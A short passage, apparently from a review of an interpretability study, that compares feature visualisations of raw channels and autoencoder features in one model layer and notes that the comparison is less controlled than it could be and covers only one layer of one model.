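Raw channels of the same layer gave worse results. One produced a mixture of eyes, paws, feathers and fur, with an activation of 14.3 compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute this to channels responding to several unrelated things. They used separate settings for raw channels and autoencoder features, chosen by eye on 30 examples of each, and where an optional setting gave mixed results they kept the better picture for each feature. The comparison is therefore less controlled than one with fixed settings. It also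 covers only one layer of one model, so whether a diffusion model's own prior would work equally well for a second diffusion model is still untested.
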